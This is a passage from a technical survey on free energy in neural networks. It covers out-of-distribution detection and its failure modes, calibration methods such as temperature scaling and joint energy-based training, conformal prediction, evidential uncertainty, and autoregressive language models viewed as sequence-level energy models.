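If the feature-strength explanation is right, some errors are unavoidable. An image with both a familiar and a new object gets a high top logit from the familiar one, so the detector accepts it. New classes that closely resemble a training class produce confident mistakes, which *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) calls the "familiarity trap". *Don't Miss Out on Novelty* (2023) also warns that the detector will consistently miss anomalies made up of new features that the network represents poorly.

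Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025), in *COSTARR*, suspect some of the lost information is still present just before the last layer. Small weights in that layer suppress features that don't help separate the known classes but could reveal an unknown one. Their detector uses the features both before and after weighting, and removing either set hurt its performance.

### Far from the data

The linear classifier on the line made distant points look familiar, and networks with ReLU units behave similarly. A ReLU unit outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. A network of such units divides the input space into finitely many regions and computes a linear function plus a constant in each. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) shows that any ray from the origin eventually enters a region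 it never leaves. From there on, every logit changes at a constant rate along the ray. The logit with the highest rate exceeds the others by a growing margin, so its class's probability tends to 1. This happens in almost every direction, under the mild condition that no two logits have the same gradient in any region.

The theorem is about confidence, but the same reasoning explains how F behaves. Along a ray, F falls without limit if at least one logit's rate is positive, and rises without limit if all the rates are negative. If the logits average zero, their rates do too, so at least one rate is positive unless they are all zero.

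If the logits are centred, exp(−F) cannot be normalised into a density over an unbounded input space, whatever the architecture. The LSE is at least log K, so exp(−F) is at least K everywhere and its integral is infinite.

In the example on the line, the integral of exp(−F) from −R to R is 2e⁻² sinh(2R), which is about 7 × 10⁷ for R = 10 and 3 × 10¹⁶ for R = 20. Restricting x to between −10 and 10 makes the input partition function finite, but 86% of the resulting probability lies beyond ±9, where only about one data point in a trillion falls.

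Pixel values have a fixed range, so the density exists for images. Hein and colleagues tested whether this range also prevents false confidence. They multiplied random noise images by a growing factor until the classifier was 99.9% confident, then forced the pixels back into the valid range. The median factor for CIFAR-10 was 8.1. Ordinary classifiers for four datasets were still more than 95% confident on 98.7% to 99.9% of the resulting images. Training the networks to be uncertain about noise, including the worst cases near each noise image, reduced this share to 3.4% for CIFAR-10 but only to 50.2% for house numbers.

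A radial basis function network avoids this problem because its logits approach zero with distance from the training data, and Hein and colleagues prove that its probabilities become nearly uniform. F then tends to −log K, the highest value it can have when logits average zero, so distant inputs look unfamiliar. But exp(−F) tends to K, so its integral over an unbounded space is still infinite. A free-energy detector can therefore work even when the density it supposedly approximates doesn't exist.

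### Blind spots in the last layer

In *FEVER-OOD*, Isaac-Medina, Che and colleagues (2024) point out a weakness that also affects nearby inputs. Suppose the feature vectors of two inputs differ by a vector δ in the null space of the last layer, meaning that w_k·δ = 0 for every class k. The two inputs then have the same logits, and therefore the same free energy. With 128 features and ten classes, the null space has at least 118 dimensions. Every other score computed from the logits, such as the top probability or the top logit, has the same weakness. A distance between feature vectors can still distinguish the two inputs.

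Some directions outside the null space have little effect on the logits. A change of length d at right angles to the null space moves the logit vector by at least d times the smallest singular value of the weight matrix, but that value may be tiny.

The proposed remedy compresses the features with an extra linear layer before the final one, and penalizes the inverse of the smallest singular value to keep that value from becoming small. Isaac-Medina and colleagues added both changes to methods that already train the free energy on synthetic outliers. The table gives the share of OOD images wrongly accepted, with features compressed to 96 for CIFAR-10 and 100 for ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

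| FPR95 | Original method | Extra layer | Penalty | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VOS | 33.30 | 29.89 | 29.16 | 25.48 |
| ImageNet-100, Dream-OOD | 39.98 | 35.60 | 65.90 | 35.93 |

The gains are real on these benchmarks, but a smaller null space is a doubtful explanation for them. Two consecutive linear layers are equivalent to one, and with ten classes the combined map still sends at least 118 of the 128 feature dimensions to zero. The extra layer only moves most of the null space earlier in the network. Compressing the CIFAR-10 features to ten dimensions can remove the final layer's null space, yet it raised the FPR95 to 37.18. Isaac-Medina and colleagues suspect that so few dimensions represent the familiar data poorly, which spoils the training on synthetic outliers.

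The penalty also affects the common shift. If the class weight vectors averaged zero, the smallest singular value would be zero. A penalty that keeps it away from zero therefore forces a nonzero average, so F can contain information that the probabilities lack. The experiments don't show whether this helps. All of them use a single random seed, and the CIFAR results are for the best penalty strength tried.

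### Would a true density be enough?

Even if a network's F equaled −log p(x) plus a constant, it could still be a poor detector. Deep generative models, which estimate densities directly, have often rated images from unfamiliar datasets as likelier than images like those they were trained on. Liu and colleagues gave this as a reason to use a classifier's energy instead, but that reason is in tension with their argument that the energy is aligned with the density.

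One possible reason for these failures is that the models estimate the density badly. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argue that a perfect estimate wouldn't solve the problem, because a density depends on the coordinates that describe the data. If f is an invertible change of coordinates, the density of the new value is

p_new(f(x)) = p(x) / |det f′(x)|

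where the determinant measures how much f stretches space around x. Say brightness x is uniform between 0 and 1, so that every value has density 1. If a camera stores x² instead, the density at the stored value is 1/(2x), which is 2.5 for a brightness of 0.2 and 0.56 for a brightness of 0.9. The bright pixel now looks more anomalous, although the scene and the information in the image are the same.

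Le Lan and Dinh prove that for almost any score, some invertible recoding of the data makes the true density equal to that score. In two or more dimensions, a recoding can swap the densities of a familiar point and an anomalous one while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. *Anomaly Detection under Coordinate Transformations* (2022) gives another example of a change of variables that makes density-based detection fail.

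Le Lan and Dinh acknowledge that such recodings are artificial, but density can also conflict with intuition in plain pixel coordinates. In their example, nearly all the pixels are shades of black and about one in a thousand is white. The black pixels are spread over a region of color space a thousand times larger than the white pixels' region, so the two have the same density. One pixel in ten thousand is a particular dark gray with a tenth of that density, so a density detector flags the gray pixels and accepts the white ones.

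F doesn't depend on the coordinates in this way. If someone recodes the images and decodes them again before they enter the network, every image keeps its F, but its density changes. So even if exp(−F) is proportional to the density in one coordinate system, it generally won't be in another.

A ratio of two densities avoids the problem because the determinant cancels. A detector can compare how likely an input is under the familiar distribution and under a background distribution of anomalies, but someone has to specify the background distribution. The loss on transformed images, described earlier, trains F towards such a ratio.

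### The wrong question

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) make the broadest attack in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. By Bayes' rule, the probability that x is OOD depends on p(x|OOD)/p(x), and p(x) alone doesn't determine this ratio. For example, if the familiar data follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and the OOD data follow one with mean 2 and the same variance, scoring points by the true density of the familiar data gives an AUROC of 0.855. A wrong model whose mean is far to the left fits the familiar data very poorly but reaches 0.921, the best possible AUROC, because it ranks points from left to right, as the ratio does.

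They found the same conflict in a real network. They fitted one Gaussian per ImageNet class to the features of a ResNet-50, much as GEM does, and then replaced the estimated covariance with the identity matrix in steps. Each step worsened the fit but improved detection. This is direct evidence against the idea that a detector improves as its score gets closer to the density.

Scores based on logits have a different flaw, according to Li and colleagues. The scores measure uncertainty about which known label is right, which isn't evidence that the input is OOD. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects and have several correct labels. Separating these ambiguous images from OOD images gave an AUROC of only about 0.6. The scores also did no better than chance at detecting striped textures, because the networks classified them as confidently as ordinary images. Over 14 ImageNet models, the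 top probability, the top logit, free energy and entropy wrongly accepted more than 60% of OOD images as in-distribution on average.

Measuring distances between features doesn't help if the network never learned the relevant features. A network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks gave dogs nearly the same features as cats, and the Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537. Li and colleagues also trained linear classifiers on the features of both familiar and OOD images, which no real detector can do. Even with features from the largest model they tested, the classifier's AUROC was more than five points below perfect on the hardest dataset.

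Le Lan and Dinh cite a proof that no test can beat random guessing when the distribution of outliers is completely unspecified, so every detector has to assume something about outliers. The free-energy score assumes that unfamiliar inputs activate the learned features weakly, and Dietterich and Guyer's experiments suggest that this is often true. Their results also improved when they trained on 80 additional classes, which suggests that features are missing partly because the training was too narrow. Li and colleagues agree that pretraining on many classes generally helps, but they object that the remaining error shrinks very slowly as models grow.

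A classifier can be trained directly to detect foreign inputs by adding a class for "anything else", but it may still miss some of them. Li and colleagues used keyboards and porcupines as the known classes, and cups and skyscrapers as examples of everything else. The classifier then recognized bottles and cans as foreign, but not hamsters or mice, which are closer to the known classes.

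## What the energy reading explains about calibration and uncertainty

Calibration depends only on p(y|x), which doesn't change when the same constant is added to every logit for an input. The free energy F does change, so a perfectly calibrated classifier can have meaningless free energies. As shown earlier, choosing the right constant for each input makes F equal −log p(x), where p(x) is the true density of the inputs. This works for any classifier, however wrong its confidences are.

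F can therefore affect calibration in only two ways. Training that shapes F also changes weights that the class probabilities depend on, so it may improve calibration as a side effect. Or a method can use F in computing the probabilities.

### Temperature scaling

The usual remedy for poor calibration makes no use of F. Neural networks tend to be overconfident, and temperature scaling, which Guo and others popularized for classifiers in 2017, corrects this with a single number T:

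1. Train the classifier as usual and freeze its weights.
2. Compute its logits on labelled examples held out from training.
3. Find the T for which softmax(f/T) has the lowest average cross-entropy on those examples.
4. Divide the logits of every later input by this T.

Dividing by a positive number keeps the logits in order, so the predicted labels and the accuracy stay the same.

Treating logits as negative energies does help to explain what T does. Write β = 1/T and Z(β) = Σ exp(βf_k), the label partition function at that temperature. Mattei and Loureiro start from two standard results of statistical physics:

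d log Z / dβ = Σ p_k f_k

d² log Z / dβ² = variance of f_k under p

Here p is the softmax at temperature T. The first derivative is the average energy with its sign flipped. The entropy is log Z − β Σ p_k f_k, so its derivative is −β times the variance, which is never positive. Raising T lowers β and therefore raises the entropy, unless all the logits are equal. It also raises the average energy, because probability moves to labels that fit the input less well. For the logits 5, 1 and 0:

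| T | Top probability | Average energy | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.9996 | −5.00 | 0.004 |
| 1 | 0.976 | −4.90 | 0.129 |
| 2 | 0.821 | −4.22 | 0.588 |
| 5 | 0.550 | −3.00 | 0.998 |

At the best T, the average energy of the correct labels equals the average energy under the model's own probabilities, because this is where the derivative of the held-out cross-entropy is zero. Suppose 100 held-out inputs all have the logits 5, 1 and 0, and the correct label is A for 80 of them, B for 12 and C for 8. The correct labels then have an average energy of −4.12, but the average under the model's probabilities at T = 1 is −4.90. Raising T to 2.14 brings the model's average to −4.12 and its top probability to 0.80, which matches the accuracy. Adding the same constant to all of an input's energies would shift both averages equally, so it doesn't affect the best T.

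The loss is convex in β and has a unique minimum if the classifier makes at least one mistake on the held-out data. If it makes none, the loss keeps falling as T approaches zero, so the procedure makes the classifier fully certain of every prediction. Mattei and Loureiro suggest requiring T ≥ 1 when the held-out set is small.

Temperature scaling has only one parameter, but that is often enough to calibrate a classifier well. In a comparison in *Confidence Calibration with Bounded Error Using Transformations* (2021), it cut the expected calibration error (ECE) of a ResNet-110 from 14.2% to 1.2% on CIFAR-100 and from 4.6% to 1.0% on CIFAR-10. The ECE of LeNet-5, a much older and smaller network, rose slightly on CIFAR-100, from 1.7% to 2.2%.

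Mattei and Loureiro correct several common beliefs about temperature. A higher T evens out the class probabilities for a single input, but not necessarily the overall class proportions. Suppose half the inputs favor A over B by 20 logits and the other half favor B by 2. At T = 1 the average probability of A is 0.56, and at T = 5 it is 0.69, because the weak preference for B fades much faster than the strong one for A. For language models, where developers apply T to one token at a time, a higher T can even lower the entropy of the whole text. Mattei and Loureiro also prove that, among corrections that are linear in the logits, only temperature scaling preserves the predicted labels in general, so a more flexible linear correction could change predictions. They doubt that overfitting fully explains overconfidence, since theoretical work on large models has found that calibration doesn't simply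 get worse as parameters are added. They consider it very much an open question why a single number works so well.

Using a single T assumes that later inputs resemble the held-out ones. *Uncertainty Calibration with Energy Based Instance-wise Scaling in the Wild Dataset* (2024) therefore starts from the fitted T and adjusts it for each input according to its free energy. *Meta Learning Low Rank Covariance Factors for Energy-Based Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) attributes overconfidence to the softmax's shift invariance and makes predictions more uniform as the energy rises. Both methods make calibration depend on F. A shift that the softmax would have cancelled now changes the confidence, so the probabilities are reliable only if the free energies are.

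### Calibration gains from joint training

Grathwohl and colleagues reported that JEM, trained both to classify and to fit a density using Langevin samples, was nearly perfectly calibrated on CIFAR-100. The ECE values below come from two later papers, *Towards Bridging the Performance Gaps of Joint Energy-based Models* (2022) for CIFAR-10 and *Generative Max-Mahalanobis Classifiers for Image Classification, Generation and More* (2021) for the other two datasets.

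| ECE | Ordinary classifier | JEM |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5.5% | 4.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 22.3% | 4.9% |
| SVHN | 1.9% | 2.1% |

The gain is large where the ordinary classifier was badly overconfident, small on CIFAR-10 and absent on house numbers. An error of 4.9% also leaves room for improvement. Yang and Ji got 2.35% on CIFAR-10 with JEM++. Grathwohl and colleagues also trained JEM on CIFAR-10 with only 4,000 labels, using the remaining images unlabeled. Calibration improved noticeably, but accuracy was 74.9%, lower than the ordinary classifier's 78.0%.

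JEM takes much more computation than temperature scaling to produce calibrated probabilities. The ResNet-110 above reached a lower calibration error on CIFAR-100 by fitting only the temperature, though it is a different network from JEM's and started from a lower error. JEM's advantage is that it needs no held-out labels.

That advantage also motivated He, Xiong and colleagues (2021), in *Joint Energy-based Model Training for Better Calibrated Natural Language Understanding Models*. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a pretrained text encoder, on tasks from GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests such as judging whether a film review is positive. Langevin steps don't work on discrete words, so they used noise contrastive estimation, which trains the energy to distinguish real sentences from artificial ones. To make the artificial sentences realistic, they hid 40% of each training sentence and had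 a fine-tuned GPT-2 write a complete version. The full energy includes GPT-2's own log-probability, so −F learns the logarithm of how much likelier a sentence is among real texts than among artificial ones, rather than the density of real text.

They compared three energies: F, the negated top logit, and the output of a separate layer that shares only the encoder with the classifier. The table gives the average ECE over nine test sets, on a scale from 0 to 1.

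| Method | Needs held-out labels | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | no | 0.102 |
| Temperature scaling, fitted on training data | no | 0.096 |
| Joint training, separate energy layer | no | 0.073 |
| Joint training, negated top logit | no | 0.069 |
| Joint training, free energy | no | 0.063 |
| Temperature scaling | yes | 0.072 |
| Scaling-binning | yes | 0.052 |

Joint training hardly changed accuracy. It calibrated the models about as well as temperature scaling, which used held-out labels, and better than the other methods tested that didn't use them. Calibration error fell most on RTE, a small dataset, from 0.279 to 0.148 with the free energy.

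### Density or regularization

Fitting a density would not improve the class probabilities in a sufficiently flexible network. The density term depends only on F, and adding the same amount to every logit changes F without changing the class probabilities, so fitting it doesn't favor any particular class probabilities. Its effect on calibration must come from the limits of real networks, which have shared weights and are trained on finite data.

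He and colleagues offer the intuition that a model aware of p(x) can be more cautious about unusual inputs. They found this pattern on film reviews. For a review with an energy of −9.37, joint training left the confidence almost unchanged, at 0.998 instead of 0.999. For one with an energy of −7.57, it lowered the confidence from 0.994 to 0.655. The pattern did not appear on QNLI, a question-answering task, although the error there still fell from 0.043 to 0.016.

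The results for the separate energy layer are also hard to reconcile with this explanation. Its energy isn't computed from the class logits, yet it achieved about three quarters of F's improvement (0.029 of 0.039). Most of the benefit apparently comes from training the shared encoder on a second task.

Piland, Sweet and colleagues (2023) ran a more direct test in *Non-Generative Energy Based Models*. They dropped JEM's sampling and penalized the length of the gradient of F with respect to the pixels of each training image. Minimizing this penalty doesn't fit a density, since a network with the same F for every image would have zero penalty. They trained five networks per method.

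| | ECE, CIFAR-10 | ECE, CIFAR-100 | Hours per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 5.0% | 22.7% | 7.5 |
| JEM | 4.1% | 8.1% | 85 |
| Gradient penalty | 1.8% | 3.3% | 15 |

The penalty did at least as well as JEM. Its advantage over JEM is uncertain, because JEM's standard error on CIFAR-100 was 3.2 points and only about half of JEM's training runs finished. Both methods clearly beat the ordinary classifier on CIFAR-100. The gradient of F is −Σ p_k ∇f_k, which for a confident prediction is nearly the negated gradient of the top logit. Penalizing this gradient probably limits overconfidence by stopping that logit from rising steeply around the training images.

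*Towards Bridging the Performance Gaps of Joint Energy-based Models* introduces an improved version of JEM that reached an ECE of 2.04% on CIFAR-10 with ten sampling steps. Increasing the steps from 5 to 20 raised F's AUROC for detecting house numbers from 0.91 to 0.98, compared with 0.67 for the original JEM, but made calibration slightly worse. If calibration improved because F had become more informative, better detection should have come with better calibration.

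The regularization explanation also fits the observation in *Stabilized training of joint energy-based models and their practical applications* (2023) that joint training helps most on hard problems and small datasets, where overfitting is worst. *Generative Cross-Entropy* (2026) proposes a different, generatively inspired loss that had the lowest ECE in five of six small-data tests. However, it attributes this result to the loss no longer rewarding indiscriminate confidence, not to an added regularizer. None of these experiments shows that all kinds of smoothing would work. Piland and colleagues smoothed one particular quantity and did not compare this with generic methods such as stronger weight decay.

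ECE is also a crude measure for settling this question. *JUCAL* (2026) points out that one can reduce it to zero, without changing accuracy, by discarding all information about individual inputs. For example, a classifier that is right 72% of the time has zero ECE if it assigns a confidence of 0.72 to every prediction. A lower ECE may therefore mean only that a network has become less confident on all inputs, which is the effect of a regularizer.

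### Saturation

Softmax confidence cannot exceed 1, but F can fall without limit. With two labels whose logits differ by a gap d, the top probability is 1/(1 + e^−d), which falls short of 1 by roughly e^−d. That shortfall is 0.007 for a gap of 5 and 0.00005 for a gap of 10, and beyond a gap of about 17 the probability rounds to exactly 1 in 32-bit arithmetic. F still falls by about one unit for each unit the top logit rises.

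*Softmax Is Not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (Akhavan Attar, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from CIFAR-100. A ResNet-56 had a confidence of 1.0 on one image and 0.998 on another, but the values of −F were 32.49 and 14.08. The network classified the first image correctly but misclassified the second, ranking the correct label 27th.

Some of this contrast is a matter of scale. Taking log(1 − p) instead of p would also spread out the confidences near 1, but it wouldn't affect a detector that only ranks inputs, except where probabilities round to 1. As shown earlier, if the logits average zero, F can be computed from the full list of probabilities. Saturation matters more for methods that use the size of a score, such as those that multiply by it.

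### Prediction sets that adapt to free energy

Conformal prediction replaces the single predicted label with a set of labels that contains the correct one with a chosen probability, say 95%. It uses a score S(x,y) that is high when label y looks wrong for input x. One common choice, APS, adds up the probabilities of y and all labels ranked above it. The procedure computes the score of the correct label for each held-out example and takes roughly the 95th percentile q of these scores. The set for each new input then includes every label whose score is at most q. If new inputs come from the same source as the held-out ones, the sets contain the correct label at least 95% of the time, however inaccurate the classifier is.

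A good method also keeps the sets small for easy inputs and makes them larger for hard ones. Akhavan Attar and colleagues multiply the score by a weight that depends on the free energy:

G(x) = (1/s) · log(1 + exp(−s·F(x)))

The constant s sets how sharply the weight bends near F = 0. For strongly negative F, G is nearly equal to −F. Multiplying all of an input's scores by G is equivalent to setting that input's threshold to q/G(x). If q were 12, the easy CIFAR-100 image above would get a threshold of 0.37 and the hard one 0.85, so more labels would qualify for the hard image.

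The coverage guarantee still holds because the weighted score, like any valid score, is computed in the same way for held-out and new inputs. It would also hold if G were based on the image's file size, so correct coverage is not evidence that F measures anything. F should be judged by how much it reduces set size. The table gives average set sizes for APS without and with the free-energy weight. The last row is for CIFAR-100 with some classes much rarer than others in training.

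| Dataset | 90% coverage | 95% coverage | 99% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 3.17 → 3.16 | 6.91 → 6.49 | 25.79 → 22.90 |
| ImageNet | 1.60 → 1.66 | 3.99 → 3.84 | 39.08 → 32.93 |
| Places365 (scenes) | 7.56 → 7.11 | 14.28 → 12.98 | 46.81 → 40.73 |
| CIFAR-100, unbalanced | 8.44 → 7.41 | 17.22 → 13.30 | 45.10 → 34.78 |

At 90% coverage the weight makes little difference on the balanced datasets, and on ImageNet it slightly enlarges the sets. At 99% it shrinks the sets by 11 to 23%. The largest gain is on the unbalanced data, where images of rare classes tend to have a higher F and so get larger sets. The baselines are unweighted scores, so these comparisons don't test whether a weight computed from the probabilities alone, such as their entropy, would do as well.

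The 95% guarantee is an average over all inputs, so coverage can be lower for a particular class or image. It doesn't hold for out-of-distribution inputs, where the best one can hope for is a conspicuously large set. When the CIFAR-100 classifier received photographs of scenes, the weight increased the average APS set at 90% coverage from 6 labels to 87 out of 100. With two other scores, RAPS and SAPS, the sets grew only from about 3.7 labels to 5.5. The APS score can't exceed 1, so every label qualifies once the threshold is above 1. RAPS and SAPS add a penalty for low-ranked labels, which keeps most of them out of the set.

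Akhavan Attar and colleagues also offer a proof that F validly measures a model's lack of knowledge, on the grounds that F is linear in −log p(x). But p(x) here is the density the model implies, which is itself defined by F, so the linear relation holds for any network, including one with arbitrary shifts.

### Ambiguous data and missing knowledge

A classifier can be uncertain for two reasons. A blurred digit may be equally likely to be a 1 or a 7, and no amount of training data would settle which it is. Researchers call this aleatoric uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge and shrinks as the training data grow, at least for inputs like those in the data. A classifier trained without images of hamsters should have high epistemic uncertainty when given one.

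Softmax probabilities express the first kind. Researchers commonly use softmax confidence to measure ambiguity and F to measure lack of knowledge, as *Predictive Uncertainty Quantification for Bird's Eye View Segmentation* (2024) does in a benchmark for driving. Three made-up inputs, with logits that average zero, show how this could work.

| Input | Logits | Entropy | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| clear and familiar | 4, −2, −2 | 0.03 | −4.00 |
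| ambiguous but familiar | 4, 4, −8 | 0.69 | −4.69 |
| unfamiliar | 0.4, 0, −0.4 | 1.05 | −1.15 |

Entropy is high for both the ambiguous and the unfamiliar input, while F is high only for the unfamiliar one. Real networks separate the two kinds of input much less cleanly. In the experiments of Li and colleagues described earlier, logit-based scores distinguished ambiguous ImageNet photographs from unfamiliar ones with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

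### Logits as evidence

A more ambitious proposal treats the exponentiated logits as counts of evidence. It uses the Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over lists of probabilities and has one positive parameter a_k for each class. These parameters behave like counts of past observations. The mean probability of class k is a_k/A, where A is the sum of the parameters, and the distribution concentrates around this mean as A grows.

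Now set a_k = exp f_k(x). The mean is then the softmax, and A is the softmax denominator, so

−F(x) = log A

The logits 5, 1 and 0 correspond to 152 observations. Subtracting 4 from each logit leaves the mean probabilities unchanged but reduces the total to 2.8 observations, which raises the standard deviation of the top probability from 0.012 to 0.079. The softmax discards this common shift, but here it changes the amount of evidence.

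The algebra is exact, but it doesn't make A, the total evidence, a count of anything. Adding the same number to every logit for an input doesn't change the cross-entropy on the mean, so an ordinary classifier's total evidence is as arbitrary as its density. The total evidence can also grow without limit far from the data, a problem that *Energy-based Epistemic Uncertainty for Graph Neural Networks* (2024) describes for graph networks. In the earlier example of two classes on a line, the linear classifier's evidence is about 7 at the center of a class and 66 million at a point eight standard deviations away.

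The amount of evidence also depends on the function that converts logits into evidence. *Ensemble-Based Dirichlet Modeling for Predictive Uncertainty and Selective Classification* (2026) compares several such functions. One of them, log(1 + exp f), gives the logits 5, 1 and 0 a total of 7.0 instead of 152, and −F is no longer the logarithm of the total. *Estimating LLM Uncertainty with Evidence* (2025) uses a language model's largest raw logits as evidence. Adding 5 to all three logits would then lower the top label's share of the evidence from 0.83 to 0.48, though the softmax probabilities would stay the same.

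Many versions also add one to each parameter, as if the network had already seen one example of each class. Shifting all the logits by a constant then changes the predicted probabilities. With logits of 5, 1 and 0, the top probability is 0.96, but subtracting 4 from each logit lowers it to 0.64. *Out-of-distribution Detection with Energy-based Models* (2023), a master's thesis, reports this problem. The arbitrary overall scale of the model's density made the classifier underconfident on some datasets, and temperature scaling corrected this on CIFAR-10.

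Evidential deep learning tries to give A a meaning by training the Dirichlet parameters with special losses. Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, show that several popular losses are equivalent and push the parameters towards a fixed target:

a_k = 1 + p(k|x)/λ

where λ is the strength of a regularization term that the developer chooses. The total is K + 1/λ. With ten classes and λ = 0.01 it is 110 for every familiar input, whether the training set has a thousand images or a million. Real lack of knowledge would shrink with more data. In their experiments the measured epistemic uncertainty stayed almost constant as the training set grew, even as accuracy improved. The measured ambiguity, which should depend only on the data, varied with λ.

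They conclude that these methods are better understood as free-energy detectors. The target resembles the margin loss of Liu and colleagues, with F near log λ for familiar inputs and near −log K for outliers, if the training includes them. In the example these values are about −4.6 and −2.3. A smaller λ widens this gap, and detection on CIFAR-10 improved as λ fell from 0.1 to 0.0001. In *Knowledge from Uncertainty in Evidential Deep Learning* (2023), Davies, Cerutti and colleagues also found that evidential training mixes the two kinds of uncertainty, and that the evidence partly reflects which classes the network tends to misclassify.

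F can thus capture one part of missing knowledge, the unfamiliarity of an input, and only as far as unfamiliar inputs activate the network's features weakly. It can't show whether a network trained on different data would have given another answer. Shen and colleagues argue that this requires several networks. They trained several on random subsets of the data, then trained a single network to reproduce the spread of those networks' predictions. The single network's epistemic uncertainty did shrink with more data, and it outperformed the standard evidential methods at detecting unfamiliar images, most clearly on CIFAR-100.

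## Next-token predictors as energy models of whole texts

Each next-token prediction of a language model has its own free energy. A generated text is a chain of these predictions, but one can also assign a single energy to the whole text. An exact formula connects the two descriptions. The formula has led to claims that next-token models can plan ahead, and it explains why sampling at a low temperature doesn't simply favour the most likely texts.

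### One normalization per token or one per text

Let x be a prompt and y_1, y_2, … the tokens of a response, the last of which is a special end token. The context s_t at step t is the prompt plus the tokens before y_t. Write q(s,y) for the logit of token y in context s, and V(s) for the LSE of all the logits in that context, so V(s) = −F(s). The model's log probability for the response is

log p(response|x) = Σ_t [q(s_t, y_t) − V(s_t)]

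An autoregressive model generates a text one token at a time, normalizing over the vocabulary at each step. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Based Sequential Models* (2019) points out that this local normalization also makes the probabilities of all complete texts add up to one, but *Energy-Based Models with Applications to Speech and Language Processing* (2024) lists it as a drawback of autoregressive models.

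A sequence-level energy model is globally normalized. It gives each complete response a score R, the negative of its energy, and normalizes once:

p(response|x) = exp R(x, response) / Σ exp R(x, any response)

The network that computes R can process the response in both directions, so the ending can affect how it evaluates an opening sentence. But the denominator has one term for every possible text. With a vocabulary of 50,304 tokens and responses of 20 tokens, that is about 10^94 terms.

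The sum of a language model's log probabilities along a text is a valid R, with a global denominator of 1. Dai and Du describe autoregressive models as energy models in this sense. The sum of the logits is not a valid R, because the subtracted terms V(s_t) differ between texts.

### Converting logits into scores

Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025), in *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models*, give a conversion that works on the raw logits. It defines a local score for each token:

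r(s,y) = q(s,y) − V(s followed by y)

For the end token, which has no next context, r = q. The reverse conversion is q(s,y) = r(s,y) + V(s followed by y). Substituting r into the language model's log probability cancels every V except the first:

log p(response|x) = Σ_t r(s_t, y_t) − V(x)

The language model is therefore an energy model of whole sequences, with R = Σ r. The log of its global denominator is V(x), the LSE at the first step.

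Take a vocabulary of two tokens, a and b, and texts of exactly two tokens, so that the second token plays the part of the end token. Suppose an energy model has these scores:

| Text | r, first token | r, second token | R | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| aa | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.102 |
| ab | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.102 |
| ba | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0.757 |
| bb | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.038 |

To find the equivalent language model, we work backward from the last token. The second-step logits equal r, so V(a) = log(e⁰ + e⁰) = 0.69 and V(b) = log(e³ + e⁰) = 3.05. The first-step logits are then 1 + 0.69 = 1.69 for a and 0 + 3.05 = 3.05 for b, and their softmax assigns probability 0.795 to b. After b, the model chooses a with probability 0.953, so the probability of the text ba is the product, 0.757, as in the table. A model that used only the local scores for its first choice would choose a with probability 0.73 and usually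 miss the best text.

Subtracting V(a) and V(b) from the first-step logits recovers the scores of 1 and 0. Adding up the logits without this correction would give ba a probability of 0.93 instead of 0.76.

The conversion between logits and local scores is one-to-one, but many sets of logits define the same probabilities. For example, adding 5 to both logits that follow a changes no probabilities, but it raises V(a) to 5.69 and lowers the local score of a as the first token from 1 to −4. The scores of the second tokens rise by 5, so R stays the same for both texts. Cross-entropy training therefore determines the differences in R between responses to the same prompt, but not how R is divided among the tokens. If the logits are log probabilities, every V is zero and r is the log probability of each token. Hallucination researchers use the same difference r, which they call spilled energy, as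 an error signal.

### The soft Bellman equation

The formula q = r + V is familiar from reinforcement learning, which trains an agent to choose actions that bring a high total reward. In the ordinary Bellman equation, the value of an action is its immediate reward plus the value of the best action available afterwards. In the soft version, the agent also earns a bonus for entropy, meaning for keeping its choices varied. The LSE then replaces the maximum, because the LSE is the highest sum of average value and entropy that any set of action probabilities can reach.

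For a language model, the context is the state and the next token is the action. Appending a token leads to exactly one new context, and no context recurs, so a single pass backwards from the end, as in the example, solves the equation exactly. In general, solving it takes repeated approximation, because an action can have random consequences and the agent can return to an earlier state. Blondel and colleagues derive the equation from the chain rule of probability, without assuming that anyone is maximizing a reward. In an ordinary pretrained model, r is computed from the logits rather than chosen as a goal.

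In post-training, developers do choose a reward. They usually maximize the average reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from a reference model, so that the new model doesn't stray too far from the old one. Tan and Hong (2025), in *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models*, emphasize that the optimum has the same form whichever algorithm developers use:

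p*(response|x) = p_ref(response|x) · exp(reward/β) / Z(x)

Suppose the reference model gives a right answer with probability 0.1 and a wrong one with probability 0.9, and only the right answer earns a reward of 1. With β = 0.5, the optimal probability of the right answer is 0.45, and with β = 0.25 it is 0.86. The optimal distribution is a sequence-level energy model. Developers can't easily sample from it, so they train a next-token model to imitate it. Blondel and colleagues describe this as distilling an energy model into an autoregressive one.

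Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Trajectory Bellman Residual Minimization*, train the logits to satisfy the soft Bellman equation. For each token they take the residual

q(s_t, y_t) − reward_t/β − log p_ref(y_t|s_t) − V(s_{t+1})

Classical methods square the residual at every step. Yuan and colleagues use one squared residual for the whole response, which avoids having to assign credit to each token when the reward depends only on the final answer. When the residuals are added up, the terms V(s_t) cancel again, leaving

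V(x) + log p(response|x) − log p_ref(response|x) − reward/β

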